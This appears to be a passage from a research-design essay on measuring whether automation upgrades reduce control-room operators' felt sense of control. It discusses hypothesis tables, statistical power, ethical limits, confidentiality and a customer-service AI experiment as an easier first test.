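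| 0.4 (0.05 to 0.75) | | Transfer in direction only; the loss may be too small to matter |
| 0 (−0.35 to 0.35) | | The doubters: work protects controllers from an important loss |
| 0 (−0.35 to 0.35) | Loss of only 0.1 in the laboratory task | Novices' results don't apply to controllers, whatever the setting |
| 0 (−0.35 to 0.35) | Corrections became slower | Automation harms performance by some other route |
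| 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | | Neither side, because the study is too imprecise |
| −0.6 (−0.95 to −0.25) | | The doubters: the effect is reversed |

The phrase "no meaningful delay" needs a limit too, such as two seconds, and the interval around the estimated delay should exclude anything longer. The researchers should publish these limits, the wording of the question and the planned analysis before the first upgrade. Otherwise, supporters and doubters could disagree about whether a loss of 0.4 is a success or negligible.

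The table also depends on both sides accepting the rating as a measure of felt control. They should agree on this in advance, perhaps by designing the study together. The first row would not persuade someone who thinks ratings merely describe who did what, unless controllers had also answered a separate question about who acted. If only that answer changed, the upgrade would have changed the division of labour but not the controller's experience of it.

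### Practical and ethical obstacles

Serious failures are too rare to provide much evidence. Suppose that each controller meets one dangerous software error every two years. In ten months, 160 controllers would meet about

160 × 10 / 24 = 67

errors, half of them before the upgrade. With some 33 errors under each system, researchers could reliably detect only a fairly large difference in correction times, of about 0.7 standard deviations. They can't plant errors in live traffic. They could, however, add one or two to the simulator sessions that many operators already attend for training, and test everyone before and after the upgrade. Everyday corrections of harmless mistakes would provide more data, though operators may treat them less urgently.

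Safety also limits when researchers can ask questions. No prompt should appear during a conflict, and controllers must be able to ignore prompts without explanation. The company needs the right to stop or reverse an upgrade at any time, even if that spoils the statistics. If a room switches back because its controllers disliked the software, researchers should keep its data and analyse it as an upgraded room, because leaving it out would remove the people whose sense of control had fallen most.

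Delaying an upgrade for a study also raises an ethical question. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers who mainly want to measure an effect can't justify the delay if they already know the change is beneficial. If the organisation wants the benefits and must proceed in stages anyway, the design is legitimate. An upgrade that clearly prevents collisions should therefore not wait for a study of how controllers feel. Researchers can ask for a random order within the schedule the company's trainers and engineers would need anyway.

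Operators may reasonably fear that their answers and takeover times will end up in a personnel file, since the study would identify who reacts slowly and who feels uninvolved. This fear would also distort the results. A controller who thinks her manager will see her rating has a reason to say that she is fully in control, and she may click more often to look busy. An outside research team could hold the data, replace names with codes and give the company only averages across rooms. Staff representatives should agree to the rules before the study, including what happens after an accident, when investigators might demand the logs. The researchers should tell operators that no promise of confidentiality could cover every such case.

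Software rarely stays the same for ten months. If the supplier improves it in month six, the rooms that switched early will have used the worse version for longer. Researchers could ask the supplier to hold back all updates except urgent repairs, or at least record which version was running during each event. If an update reaches every upgraded room on the same date, the effect changes with the calendar date rather than with practice. According to *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024), the standard analysis is relatively robust to that kind of change. But if the effect also depends on practice, a few rooms would hardly be enough to separate the two influences.

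Getting access to workplaces may be the greatest obstacle. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) calls the logistical cost of randomising teams or offices extraordinary and notes that the firms willing to do it are mostly large and well funded. An organisation that runs control rooms would also have to consider its regulator, and might not want evidence published that its staff feel like bystanders.

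Customer service is an easier place to start. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in which Alibaba gave an AI assistant to some of 5,940 new service agents and not to others. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents worked remotely and the company could assign each one separately, so researchers would not need dozens of comparable control rooms. Adding a question about felt control to a random sample of supervised chats would take little effort. The answers would come from people who supervise a machine for a living, and would test whether the laboratory effect runs in the same direction at work. They would not show how a controller feels when a mistake could kill people, but they might persuade the owner of a few control rooms that researchers can ask the question without disrupting the work.
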